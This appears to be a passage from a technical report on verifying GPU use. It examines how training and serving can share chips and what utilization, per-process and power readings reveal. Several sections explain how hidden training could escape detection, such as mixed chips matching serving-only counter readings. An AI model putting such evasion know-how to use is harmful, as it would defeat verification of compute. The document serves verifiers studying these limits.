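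The same researchers compared the basic methods in 31 set-ups on the A100, each with time limits for answering requests. The second job was usually training. With time-slicing, an average of 49% of requests met their limits, and the second job ran at 51% of the speed it reached alone. With MPS and no caps, only 4% of requests were on time, but the second job ran at 84% of its speed alone. With MIG, 88% of requests were on time, but the second job ran at only 14%. Reserving SMs under MPS did about as well as MIG (87% and 17%, over 30 of the set-ups), even though it doesn't divide bandwidth. But the serving jobs in these set-ups were image models and BERT-large, and token generation in a large language model depends much more on bandwidth.

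Operators who have promised customers fast answers are therefore unlikely to run training under MPS without caps, though those who don't mind slow answers could get a lot of training done that way.

### One process that trains and serves

Instead of running training and serving as separate processes, a developer can write a single program that does both and puts each kind of work in its own stream. A stream is a sequence of GPU commands that run in order, but commands in different streams may run in any order or at the same time (Searles, 2021, *GPU Concurrency*). Both streams belong to one context, so their kernels can overlap without MPS.

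Gilman and Walls tested this arrangement and gave the inference stream higher priority. Requests to four image models still took 1.75 to about 4 times as long as they did alone, because priority affects only work that has not yet started. The two jobs can share a process, though performance may be poor.

Training and serving can share memory directly if they run as streams in one process, whereas separate processes have separate address spaces and need a special mechanism to share data. A LoRA job in the same process as the server can therefore easily use the server's copy of the frozen weights.

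None of the definitions above covers this arrangement. The program has one context, so time-slicing has no second context to switch to. If it connects to MPS, it is a single client, and under MIG it occupies a single instance. An operator could give a verifier an accurate list of every process, partition and MPS client on the chip without revealing the training. The operator therefore has to declare what computation each process performs, including whether it updates any model's weights.

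When training and serving run in one process, per-process records of memory or GPU time can't separate them, because both jobs have the same process number. If they ran in two processes, the records would show a second program, unless the monitoring tool assigned all activity to the MPS server. Sharing a process also removes another sign of a second job, the memory overhead of a second context.

A record of individual kernels would be more useful, because a backward pass and an optimizer update launch kernels that serving doesn't need. Such records are technically possible, since Khodabandehlou and colleagues' software observed every kernel launch inside the driver, including those from NVIDIA's closed libraries. However, the kernels of a training job's forward pass would still be hard to tell from those of prompt processing, and the record would come from software that the operator controls.

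## Schedulers that run training beside serving

Khodabandehlou and colleagues found in tests that an operator who relies on time-slicing, MPS or MIG alone tends to get either late answers or little training. A scheduler, software that chooses what the GPU does next, can improve both response times and the amount of training done. Researchers built the schedulers described here to make fuller use of expensive chips, not to hide training. A verifier can use the results to estimate how finely training and serving can mix on one chip, and how much training fits beside a serving job.

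The schedulers differ mainly in how much work they run before switching, from hours of GPU time down to a few hundred tokens.

### Idle hours and training steps

An operator can lend a whole GPU to a training job while nobody is using the model it serves. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to services with irregular traffic. If each service gave up its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request, the GPUs would be free 47.8% of the time, and a service would take each one back about 99 times a day. The median free window lasted only 62 seconds, but windows longer than an hour made up 59% of the free time. A training job would therefore get most of its time in a few long windows. It would have the chip to itself during each window, so a verifier would only have to classify one job.

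Gandiva (2018) was an early scheduler for jobs that share a GPU. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it time-sliced training jobs and measured how quickly each one got through its mini-batches (the data processed in each training step). If two jobs slowed each other too much, Gandiva separated them. It required changes to the jobs' software framework.

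A serving job can't wait as long for its turn as a training job can. In one example from *FlexLLM* (Miao, Oliaro and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuning step on the large open model LLaMA-2-70B took 1,500 ms, while a serving iteration took 50 ms. A serving iteration gives each waiting user one new token, so a user who had to wait for a whole training step would notice the pause.

### Single kernels

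Orion (Strati, Ma and Klimovic, EuroSys 2024) schedules individual kernels. Before two jobs share a chip, Orion profiles their kernels and labels each one compute-bound or memory-bound. It then intercepts the jobs' kernel launches and pairs kernels with opposite labels, so one uses the tensor cores while the other reads memory. For example, a matrix multiplication from a backward pass could run beside a token-generation kernel.

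*SpecInF* (2025) applies a similar idea in reverse, running inference kernels in the idle gaps that each GPU has when a training job spans several GPUs. It reports up to 14 times as much offline inference as TGS, an earlier system. For inference with users waiting, it reports 95th-percentile latency 67% lower than under MPS, with no slowdown in training. A chip that an operator has declared for training may therefore also be serving users, for the same commercial reasons.

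### Tokens in one batch

The systems that mix training and serving most closely put both in the same batch. They rely on LoRA or similar methods, so users' tokens and training tokens go through the same large frozen matrices, and only the small added matrices differ. Miao and colleagues built FlexLLM this way.

FlexLLM first fills each iteration with the users' tokens, then adds as many training tokens as it can while keeping the iteration's predicted time within the latency target. With a 13-billion-parameter model and a target of 50 ms, an iteration had room for at most 384 tokens, so a training example of 1,024 tokens goes through the model in several pieces. The backward pass also runs in pieces, from the end of the text to the start. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, FlexLLM has to accumulate some of the gradients until it reaches the start. The result is meant to be the same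 as training on the whole text at once.

In the forward pass, FlexLLM processes training and serving tokens together in a single kernel, so no one could attribute that kernel to one job, even with a complete record of kernel launches. The backward pass has separate kernels, which FlexLLM runs in their own stream.

*DeltaServe* keeps each training example whole and treats it as a prompt that needs no answer. The server processes it together with users' prompts and saves the input to each layer. For a typical model with 8 billion parameters, that takes 0.25 MB per token (32 layers, 4,096 numbers per layer and 2 bytes per number). Once the server has processed 256 training tokens, a second process under MPS does the backward pass and the optimizer update. This second process recomputes whatever the server didn't save and reads the server's weights through shared GPU memory, so the GPU needs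 only one copy of the model.

To decide how many training tokens to admit, the scheduler predicts how long the next forward step will take:

T ≈ α Σ(nᵢ + B)² + β(Σnᵢ + B) + γF + εK + c

Here nᵢ is the length of each prompt in the step, B is the number of users receiving tokens, F is the number of training tokens and K is the size of the key-value cache. The first two terms cover attention and the feed-forward layers, the next two cover saving activations and reading the cache, and c is a fixed overhead. *DeltaServe* fits the constants before serving starts and adjusts them as it runs.

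Suppose users should get their first token within 400 ms and the oldest request has already waited 150 ms, which leaves 250 ms for the step. If the users' work alone would take 180 ms, the scheduler can add training examples, shortest first, until the predicted step time reaches 250 ms. It also checks whether the step would meet the target for users who are already receiving tokens and whether there is enough memory to save the activations.

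The backward pass can run during token generation because token generation leaves much of the arithmetic capacity free. When a prompt arrives, the backward pass stops at the next layer boundary, so training can pause within a small part of one step.

### Results from test systems

*DeltaServe* has the most detailed recent results for training beside language-model serving. Its main tests used a server with four 40 GB A100s to serve the open model Llama 3-8B while fine-tuning a LoRA adapter for it. One baseline used three GPUs for serving and the fourth only for training. The other was LLMStation, a 2025 system that adds training work while the server generates tokens.

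The tests used two artificial request patterns and a 20-minute record from Nutanix, a company that runs a coding assistant. The load in the Nutanix record averaged about 60% of capacity.

| Requests | DeltaServe: training tokens per second | Training compared with one dedicated GPU | Mean latency compared with separate GPUs | LLMStation: training tokens per second | LLMStation: requests within target |
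|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts | 1,797 | +77% | +22% | about 510 | 100% |
| Longer, heavier bursts | 1,233 | +21% | −20% | about 470 | 83% |
| Nutanix record | 1,418 | +40% | +45% | about 490 | 85% |

*DeltaServe* met its latency targets for every request. In the heavier bursts, it responded faster than the baseline with separate GPUs because it could pause training and serve on all four GPUs. On the Nutanix record, the average request took 45% longer than with separate GPUs but still met the targets, which allowed 400 ms for the first token and 120 ms for each later one.

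The gains over a dedicated GPU probably depend on a weak baseline. Judging by the percentages, the dedicated GPU trained on about 1,000 tokens per second. At roughly 4 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 32 trillion FLOP per second, about a tenth of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. A better-tuned job on the dedicated GPU might have matched or beaten the shared system. The LLMStation figures also come from the developers of a competing system.

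At 1,418 tokens per second, the four GPUs would train on about 120 million tokens a day. That is plenty for many fine-tuning jobs, but a tiny fraction of the tokens used to pre-train a frontier model.

*DeltaServe* also ran on a single chip, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory, using a scaled-down version of the Nutanix record. It trained on 972 tokens per second with one serving program and 484 with another, and met the targets for every request. In a separate test on part of the record, training only when the server was idle processed 507 tokens per second and raised average latency by 2%. Adding training tokens to users' batches raised the rate to 934 but also increased latency.

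Miao and colleagues tested FlexLLM at a larger scale, using 4, 8 and 16 A100s for models with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters, with latency targets of 50, 80 and 110 ms per token. Their baseline gave serving as many GPUs as it needed and used the rest for fine-tuning. Under light load, the two systems trained equally fast. Under medium load, FlexLLM trained up to 1.6 times as fast. Under heavy load, the baseline had no GPUs left for training, while FlexLLM kept at least 80% of its peak training speed. The choice of baseline explains much of the heavy-load result, since any form of sharing would have allowed more training than the baseline did. These figures come from an early version of the system.

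None of these results came from a live service. *DeltaServe* replayed production requests on test servers, and Miao and colleagues used a supercomputer. One of FlexLLM's tests followed a request pattern from Microsoft Azure, but that pattern came from cloud functions and may not resemble chatbot traffic.

### How the jobs slow each other down

Two jobs on one chip interfere when they compete for its SMs, cache or memory bandwidth. In *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper*, Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) measured these effects separately by running language models beside small test kernels, each built to use up one resource.

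A job can block another by holding registers, even while it does no useful work. In one test, running a kernel that only slept for about 10 ms beside Llama 3.1-8B on an H100 raised the model's 90th-percentile time between tokens from 7.5 to 16.6 ms. The sleeping kernel held 2,048 of an SM's 65,536 registers, which left 63,488. One of the model's kernels needed 64,512 per block, so it could not start until the sleeping kernel finished.

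Kernels that fit on the same SM compete to issue instructions, and an SM in these tests could issue at most four per clock cycle. On an RTX 3090, token generation in a small model slowed only from 5.6 to 6.2 ms while the neighbouring kernel issued up to 2.9 instructions per cycle. When the neighbouring kernel issued 3.45 per cycle, token generation slowed to 10.7 ms.

An experiment by Elvinger and colleagues exposes a flaw in Orion's rule. They ran a compute-bound kernel beside a memory-bound one, a pair that should run well together under that rule. The memory-bound kernel took twice as long because the compute-bound kernel was already issuing 3.99 instructions per cycle. Two of Orion's developers, Strati and Klimovic, took part in the study.

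Reserving separate SMs for each job removes both of these problems but leaves the cache and memory bandwidth shared. In one test, two copying kernels on separate SMs slowed each other by up to 2.15 times because their combined data no longer fit in the H100's 50 MB cache. With much larger data, the slowdown was only 1.12 times, since each kernel was already reading mostly from main memory. Token generation also reads mostly from main memory, so competition for bandwidth affects it more than competition for cache. Llama 3.1-8B took 16.9 ms per token on 64 of the H100's SMs, and 22 ms when a copying kernel on the other SMs used most of the bandwidth.

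Interference is also lopsided. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PairSight*, ran pairs of inference jobs on an A100 and divided each operation's time beside a neighbour by its time alone on the same number of SMs. Compute-bound operations stayed close to 1 whatever ran beside them. Memory-bound ones ranged from almost no slowdown to more than twice their normal time, depending on the neighbour. The researchers approximate an operation's time as

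T ≈ T_compute + N_miss (L_base + Q_shared)

where N_miss counts its accesses to the shared cache and memory, L_base is the normal delay of each access and Q_shared is the extra wait caused by the neighbour's traffic. A compute-bound operation can do other arithmetic while it waits, which hides much of the delay.

Liu and colleagues did not test training, but their model suggests that token generation would slow down more than the matrix multiplications of a training step, because token generation is usually memory-bound. The optimizer update in full training should slow the job running beside it especially badly, while LoRA's should slow it much less because it updates so few weights.

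Slowdown also depends on timing. *ROOMIE* (Faye, Faticanti and colleagues, 2026) paired a compute-heavy image model with a memory-heavy one on a small NVIDIA Jetson device, and the two ran 2 and 5 times slower than alone. Pairing the memory-heavy model with a more balanced one worked much better because their demanding kernels overlapped less often. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2025) reports that kernel time could reach about 1.5 times its profiled value with at most two inference batches running at once.

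A scheduler can predict these slowdowns fairly well if it has profiled both jobs. Liu and colleagues' predictor had an average error of 4.3%, compared with 19.0% for a rule based on the compute-bound and memory-bound labels. For pairs that included a language model, the predictor's error was 10.3% and the rule's was 45.0%. The predictor's error rose to 30.2% when the language models were new to it. A verifier trying to work out why answers were slow would have a harder problem, because the second job would be unknown.

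### What limits the training that fits

Memory is the first limit. FlexLLM and DeltaServe save memory by sharing the frozen weights between training and serving. Full training of the served model normally needs its own copy of the weights, because updating a shared copy would change the answers users get.

Activation memory is more flexible. A layer's saved input is mainly useful for computing gradients of that layer's weights, and frozen weights don't need those gradients. Miao and colleagues cut activation memory by 85 to 87% compared with a standard LoRA program by discarding such activations, recomputing some others and processing the text in pieces. *DeltaServe* stores only about 64 MB of activations for its 256 training tokens, though recomputing the rest takes some temporary memory. Yang and colleagues measured a LoRA step on 1,024 tokens that held 15.8 GiB, for a model three times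 as large. A verifier therefore can't assume that LoRA training will always make memory use swing by many gigabytes.

Operators also have to leave some memory free, because a job that runs out usually crashes. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues trained a program to predict the range a training job's memory use would fall into. It was right for 82 to 87% of image and transformer models of the kinds it had trained on, but did worse on real models it hadn't seen.

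The next limit is how long users will wait. *DeltaServe* allowed 0.4 seconds for the first token on its A100s. *Loquetier* (2025), another system that fine-tunes and serves LoRA adapters together, set a maximum wait of 6 seconds and an average of 200 ms for each later token. An operator whose users accept waits that long can add far more training to each batch. Operators can therefore hide very different amounts of training capacity on the same hardware, and a verifier needs to know the promised latency to estimate how much.

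Training across many chips adds a third limit. In ordinary synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until every chip has finished the current one, so one slow chip delays them all. Suppose a step takes one second, and each chip independently has a 5% chance of being delayed half a second by a burst of requests. On one chip, the average delay is 2.5%. With eight chips, at least one is late in 34% of steps, so the average delay is 17%. With 100 chips, at least one is late in nearly every step, and training takes about 50% longer.

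This example assumes that bursts hit each chip independently. If requests surged on every chip at once, fewer steps would be late. The slowdown is also smaller when one serving model is split across several GPUs, because those GPUs already process each batch together. It is worst when separate copies of the server, each with its own users, have to combine gradients.

Developers generally reserve chips for large training jobs. Gao and colleagues describe gang scheduling, in which a job gets all of its GPUs at once or none of them. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) says that training large models requires a large, fixed allocation. Elastic training instead lets a job continue as the number of GPUs changes. Changing the set of GPUs usually means saving the job's state and restarting, so elastic training suits idle windows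 of an hour better than gaps of a few milliseconds. Training in the gaps of a serving fleet is therefore most practical as many separate fine-tuning jobs, each on one chip or a few.

### Reinforcement learning

The training and serving described so far were separate jobs, but reinforcement learning on language models combines both in one job. The model generates several answers to a task, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model generates the next set.

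The chip does the same work during generation as in serving, and it runs ordinary training steps during the update. Developers often use the same chips for both phases.

An H100 has enough memory to fully train a model with 2 billion parameters. The model's weights take up 4 GB, so reading them once takes about 1.3 ms. Generating 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each in parallel requires reading the weights 1,000 times, which takes at least 1.3 seconds, not counting reads of the cache. Training once on those 64,000 tokens takes about 0.8 seconds at peak speed. By this rough calculation, a training job that alternates between these steps would spend more than 60% of each cycle generating answers, which is work that resembles serving.

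Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total arithmetic if the developer trains once on every generated token. If the developer generates eight answers (rollouts) for each one used in training, generation's share rises to 73%. Anyone writing a rule that limits training compute has to specify whether rollouts count, because including them can make the total several times larger.

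Generation and updates can also run on different chips. *ROSE* (2026) runs rollouts on GPUs that are also serving users. It keeps both the serving model and the model being trained in memory, and shifts resources between them as request traffic changes. In its tests, simpler methods, such as moving whole GPUs from one job to the other, missed the latency targets and slowed the rollouts.

A GPU that generates rollouts runs no backward pass or optimizer if the weight updates happen elsewhere. A verifier who looked for those operations would find none, even though part of the chip's output would be used to train a model. A rollout differs from an answer to a user in where the text goes afterwards, so the operator would have to declare the text's destination separately.

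## What utilization counters show when jobs share a chip

A verifier looking for a second job on a chip could start with utilization readings, because many operators already collect them to see how busy their GPUs are. NVIDIA provides basic readings through NVML, its monitoring library, and more detailed ones through DCGM, which uses hardware counters on the chip.

### What each reading measures

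NVML's GPU utilization is the percentage of time when at least one kernel was running, according to NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*. A kernel that occupies one SM for a whole second therefore gives the same 100% as a kernel that fills all 132 SMs of an H100. A server that generates tokens without a break is already near 100%, so adding a training job would barely change the figure. NVML's memory utilization is the percentage of time when the GPU was reading or writing its main memory, not the percentage of memory in use.

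NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines the DCGM counters. One of them, graphics engine activity, is the fraction of time any part of the graphics or compute engines was busy, so it is close to NVML's GPU utilization.

SM activity is the fraction of time an SM has at least one active warp (a group of 32 threads that the SM runs together), averaged over all SMs. A warp waiting for data counts as active, so token generation can produce high SM activity while the tensor cores do very little.

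SM occupancy is the number of warps on an SM divided by the maximum it can hold. A second job can raise occupancy by adding warps, but low occupancy doesn't mean the SM has room for them. The SM may be short of registers, as it was in Elvinger and colleagues' tests.

Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles when the tensor cores' pipeline was active. It is the best of these readings for finding the dense arithmetic of training, but prompt processing uses the tensor cores too. It also doesn't measure arithmetic exactly. In NVIDIA's example, a test program on an A100 reached a tensor activity of about 93% but performed 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of the chip's peak. The clock was probably running below its maximum speed, so a verifier would also need the clock speed to convert tensor activity into FLOP.

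DCGM has separate counters for 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores. The 32-bit counter is a poor way to detect Adam's 32-bit optimizer update, because the update does little arithmetic and the counter also includes integer operations, which serving also uses.

Memory-bandwidth activity is the fraction of cycles in which data moves to or from the chip's main memory. The practical maximum is about 0.8, so a reading of 0.6 is three-quarters of that maximum. Token generation and optimizer updates produce high readings.

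DCGM reports PCIe and NVLink traffic in bytes per second. NVLink traffic can come from training on several chips or from serving a model split across them.

### Sampling rates

DCGM takes utilization readings once a second by default, and users can shorten the interval to 100 ms. NVML's utilization figures cover between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product. DCGM averages each reading over the interval, so 1 GB sent within one second appears as 1 GB per second whether the transfer was steady or came in a burst. DCGM's readings also don't identify which kernels caused the activity.

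Averaging hides much of the drop in tensor activity during an optimizer update. For a model with 2 billion parameters, Adam moves about 28 bytes per parameter at each update, assuming 16-bit gradients and working weights. The total is 56 GB, which takes an H100 about 19 ms to move. Suppose tensor activity is 0.8 during the rest of the training step and zero during the update. A 100 ms reading that contains the whole update would fall to 0.65, but a one-second reading with one update would fall only to 0.785. Ordinary changes in a serving job's load could easily cause a drop as small as the one in the one-second reading. A LoRA update is shorter, so it would lower the readings less.

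Slower patterns are easier to see in utilization counters. Suppose each chip in a training job sends 5 GB of gradients per step. If a step takes four seconds and the exchange takes less than one, a one-second NVLink reading will rise about once every four seconds, and that regular pulse would be useful evidence of training. If a step takes half a second, the reading will stay near 10 GB per second, with no visible pulse.

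A verifier also has to know which counters the chip can read together. According to NVIDIA, the V100 can't collect SM activity and tensor activity at the same time, but the T4 can. When a user requests an incompatible combination, DCGM samples the counters in groups and estimates each one. At high sampling rates this can return zeros, so a zero doesn't prove that the chip was idle.

Readings can also be missing for innocent reasons. Developers' profiling tools, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, need the same hardware counters as DCGM, so operators pause DCGM's collection while those tools run. The pause leaves blank values for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. Only an administrator can read the counters, so a verifier normally depends on the operator for both the readings and an explanation of the gaps.

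### Three ways to get the same tensor activity

NVIDIA points out that very different patterns of work can produce a tensor activity of 0.2. The table shows what two other counters would read for each pattern.

| Work during the interval | Tensor activity | SM activity | Graphics engine activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the SMs use their tensor cores fully, all the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
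| All the SMs use their tensor cores fully, a fifth of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All the SMs use their tensor cores at a fifth of the full rate, all the time | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

NVIDIA recommends SM activity for telling these cases apart, but by its definition the counter reads 0.2 both when a fifth of the SMs are active all the time and when all of them are active a fifth of the time. Graphics engine activity distinguishes those two cases. A verifier therefore needs both counters to distinguish all three patterns, and a real workload may combine the patterns.

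Operators often collect DCGM's readings through DCGM-Exporter, a program that passes them to monitoring systems. Its default metrics include tensor, memory-bandwidth and graphics engine activity, but NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists SM activity and occupancy as optional. With only the defaults, a chip using a fifth of its SMs fully could look the same as a chip using all of them at a fifth of the rate. A verifier would have to ask the operator to turn on the SM activity metric before the monitoring period, because nobody can recover the data afterwards.

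### A serving chip and a mixed chip with equal readings

The same problem arises when a verifier compares a chip that only serves with one that also trains. Suppose tensor activity is 0.8 and memory-bandwidth activity is 0.3 during prompt processing, and that they are 0.05 and 0.7 during token generation. Suppose also that training loads the chip in the same way as prompt processing, and that all the SMs are active whenever the chip is working. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. Over one second, three chips would give these averages:

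| Chip | Work in one second | Tensor activity | SM activity | Memory-bandwidth activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0.25 s of prompts, then idle | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Serving and training | 0.1 s of prompts, 0.1 s of training, 0.8 s of token generation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary serving | 0.2 s of prompts, 0.8 s of token generation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The prompts-only chip could belong to an operator who handles prompts and token generation on separate chips. Its tensor activity is the same as the mixed chip's, but either of the other two counters distinguishes them. So if an operator declared the mixed chip as prompts-only, a verifier could see that it was doing something else.

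None of these counters distinguishes the mixed chip from the ordinary serving chip. Graphics engine activity would be 1.0 on both, and NVLink traffic wouldn't help if the training job used only one chip.

Real training differs somewhat from prompt processing, so the counters on two real chips wouldn't match to two decimal places. The match is closest for LoRA, because its optimizer update is short. To use the small remaining differences, a verifier would need to know the serving load very accurately, and that load can change within seconds.

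The two chips process different numbers of prompt tokens. If tensor activity is roughly the fraction of peak speed, an H100 serving an 8-billion-parameter model processes about 5,000 prompt tokens in 0.1 seconds. The ordinary serving chip therefore processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second. The mixed chip processes 5,000, and its LoRA job trains on about 2,500 tokens a second. An observer can't detect this difference from the counters without a trustworthy record of the tokens served.

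### Visibility under MIG

MIG makes serving and training easier to compare if they run in separate GPU instances, because DCGM can report activity for each instance as well as for the whole chip. In NVIDIA's example, a 40 GB A100 is split into two instances with 42 SMs each, and both run a test load. Each instance's graphics engine activity is about 0.986, while the whole chip's is 0.845.

These figures agree because each instance's reading is relative to its own SMs. To convert to whole-chip units, a verifier weights each instance by its share of the SMs:

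A_chip = Σ (SMᵢ / SM_total) × Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activity of instance i, and the total SM count is 98, the number in the largest MIG profile, although this A100 has 108. The example gives (42 + 42)/98 × 0.986 = 0.845. The same calculation turns the instances' tensor activity of 0.952 into 0.816, which is also what DCGM reports for the chip.

Now suppose a serving job runs on a 56-SM instance at a tensor activity of 0.05, while a training job runs on the 42-SM instance at 0.40. The whole-chip reading is again 0.20, but the instance readings show that most of the tensor work is in the smaller partition. The verifier can therefore classify each job separately, although the 0.40 reading doesn't prove that anyone is training, because heavy prompt processing could produce the same value.

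The conversion may not always work with unequal instances. In *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user divided an H100 into instances with 60, 32, 16 and 16 SMs. Graphics engine activity was above 0.98 in all four instances but 0.422 for the whole chip. The conversion gives 0.93 if the total is the chip's 132 SMs, or 0.99 if it is the 124 SMs in the instances.

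The tensor readings in the same report suggest that the formula is right and the 0.422 is wrong. Weighting the four instances' tensor readings by their share of the 124 SMs gives 0.88, and DCGM reported 0.876 for the whole chip. Tensor cores can't be active 88% of the time on a chip that is working only 42% of the time. The 0.422 equals three-sevenths of 0.984, the activity of the three-slice instance, so DCGM may have counted only that instance. This is a single report, but a verifier would be safer using tensor activity to check instance readings against the whole chip.

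Comparing the listed instances' tensor activity with the whole-chip reading could help find an unlisted instance. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026), the September 2026 version does not support changes to the MIG layout while running, and operators have to restart it after creating or removing an instance. Until they do, a new instance might be missing from the list even though its work still contributes to the whole-chip reading. If the listed instances account for much less activity than that reading, the verifier can ask what caused the rest.

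Enabling MIG also reduces the utilization data available through NVML. According to *Device Queries*, part of NVIDIA's NVML manual, GPUs with MIG enabled don't support queries for the chip's utilization, the utilization of individual processes or NVML's stored utilization samples. Lists of running processes remain available, and administrators can usually query them for each instance, though not when the GPU hosts virtual GPUs.

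Even DCGM's readings are per partition, not per job. Two jobs that share an instance through MPS, or run in the same process, produce one set of readings. Jobs in separate compute instances are easier to distinguish because the September 2026 version of DCGM-Exporter can collect readings for each compute instance, even when several share a GPU instance.

### Visibility under time-slicing and MPS

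Without MIG, DCGM's hardware counters cover the whole chip, and even its fastest readings are too slow to separate the turns of time-sliced jobs.

NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service in Kubernetes*, whose examples use software from 2024, says that DCGM-Exporter can't associate its readings with containers when Kubernetes shares a GPU through MPS. NVIDIA states the same limitation for time-slicing. So an operator may know which containers share a chip but have no measurement of each one's tensor activity.

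This may have changed for time-slicing. In May 2026 NVIDIA added per-process readings to DCGM-Exporter "for time-sharing and MIG", but it didn't list them or mention MPS. They may be basic figures such as memory use, since NVIDIA says the hardware counters measure a device or an instance, not individual processes.

On GPUs without MIG, NVML reports SM and memory utilization, among other figures, for each process that was active during the last sample period. If training and serving run as separate time-sliced processes, a verifier can see that there are two and roughly how busy each was. The verifier can't tell from these figures whether a process is training or serving, because they don't separate tensor work from other kernels.

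NVML has a separate query for listing MPS processes, but NVIDIA doesn't say in its description of per-process utilization whether the measurement works for them. In *DCGM exporter does not export mps process id's*, a forum user reports that MPS process IDs appear in nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status tool, but not in DCGM-Exporter. A verifier who saw only the exporter's output could therefore miss a process that nvidia-smi would show.

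Software can also present a whole-chip reading as if it belonged to one job. In *DCGM-Exporter*, another forum thread, a user found identical readings for every pod (a Kubernetes unit of one or more containers) on a time-sliced GB10 chip. DCGM doesn't support the GB10, so this is weak evidence about data-center GPUs. But a verifier who sees the same high figure for two containers could wrongly conclude that both are busy, when one might be doing nearly all the work.

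Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for managing GPU clusters, can display DCGM counters for each pod and workload, though this is off by default. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to turn the display on but not how the software divides a reading between jobs on the same chip. A verifier should ask whether a job's figure is a separate measurement, an estimate or a copy of the whole chip's reading.

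### Which form of sharing reveals more

Hardware partitioning with MIG gives a verifier more detail about what each job is doing if the jobs run in separate instances and the operator uses DCGM, even though the same isolation should remove slowdowns that might otherwise reveal hidden training. But MIG removes NVML's per-process utilization, so time-slicing is better for seeing how busy each process was. DCGM's tensor activity is more useful for distinguishing training from serving, because it can show dense arithmetic in an instance declared for token generation.

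This comparison comes from NVIDIA's documentation and a few user reports, not from a test with training and serving. It also assumes the readings are accurate. MIG doesn't report power for each instance, so its per-instance readings cover only activity and memory.

In the table, "per job" assumes that training and serving run in separate processes and, under MIG, in separate GPU instances. Entries marked "probably" follow from NVIDIA's descriptions of the counters, but its examples don't show them.

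| Reading | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and memory utilization (NVML) | Per chip only | Per chip only | Unavailable |
| Utilization of each process (NVML) | Per job | Unclear | Unavailable |
| Graphics engine and tensor activity (DCGM) | Per chip only | Per chip only | Per job |
| SM activity, SM occupancy and memory-bandwidth activity (DCGM) | Per chip only | Per chip only | Probably per job |
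| PCIe and NVLink traffic (DCGM) | Per chip only | Per chip only | Probably per chip only |
| Amount of memory in use (NVML) | Per job | Probably per job | Per job |

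## Dividing one power reading between two jobs

NVIDIA's tools report power only for the whole chip, even when MIG gives each instance its own activity readings. The same is true with time-slicing, and the user in *DCGM-Exporter* found identical utilization and power readings for every job on a shared chip. On the H100 and H200, nvidia-smi also shows memory power, which *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) recorded alongside the total, but that figure covers all of the chip's memory and doesn't separate jobs.

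Power attribution means dividing the chip's total power among its jobs. Most researchers who study it want it for carbon reports and energy bills, but a verifier would use it to check what a partition is running. If a partition declared for token generation seemed to draw as much power as dense arithmetic needs, the verifier would have a reason to look for training there.

### Idle power and active power

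A GPU draws power even when nothing is running. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research India, reports an idle power of about 85 W for an 80 GB A100 at clock speeds above 1,200 MHz. The chip's peak power is about 400 to 450 W. Active power is the power that running jobs add to the idle power.

No job causes the idle power, so the IBM researchers divide it among the partitions with jobs in proportion to their number of slices. If the idle power is 85 W and one job has two slices while another has three, their shares are 34 W and 51 W. When the second job ends and nothing replaces it, the first partition's share rises to 85 W, although its work hasn't changed. A verifier should therefore compare active power, which depends on what the jobs do.

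Calculating active power requires subtracting the right idle power from the reading. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which an idle GPU allocated to a program drew about 20 W more than an empty one, because its clock stayed at maximum speed. The paper leaves open whether MIG or MPS changes this. A verifier who subtracted the wrong idle power could be off by about 20 W before dividing the rest between the two jobs.

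### Why simple rules fail

The simplest way to divide power is by partition size. CEEMS's *Energy consumption estimation*, the documentation of a tool for tracking energy use on computing clusters, describes this method. If an A100 draws 140 W and has partitions of one, two and four slices, the method assigns them 20, 40 and 80 W. (The documentation mistakenly prints 40 W for the largest.) For time-sliced virtual GPUs, the tool splits the power equally. These estimates can't be used to detect training, because a partition gets the same share whether it is training a model or idle.

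Vamja and colleagues looked for a better rule for converting activity readings into watts, one still simple enough to run inside the GPU's driver. For this to work, a given level of activity would have to correspond to about the same power in every program, and the power of two jobs would have to add up when they ran together. The researchers tested these conditions on V100 and A100 GPUs. They used ten versions of a matrix-multiplication program, a stress test called GPUBurn and inference with several language models, but no training job.

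Activity was a poor guide to power among programs that do the same matrix calculation. The least optimized one drew 60 to 120 W while its 32-bit arithmetic units were active only 1 to 5% of the time. The most optimized versions kept those units active up to 80% of the time but drew at most about 200 W.

Power also depends on the numbers a program processes. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* found that power differed by up to 100 W depending on how the input arrays were filled, for example with constant or random values. Random data makes the transistors switch more often. The activity counters would presumably read about the same in both cases.

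The IBM researchers tested whether the power draws of two programs add together by running one that did 32-bit arithmetic beside one that did 64-bit arithmetic. They kept the data on the chip so that traffic to main memory wouldn't affect the result. When each program ran alone, its power rose in a straight line with activity. They used those two lines to predict the power of the programs running together, but the chip drew much less than predicted. The gap was smaller when both programs used the same type of arithmetic unit.

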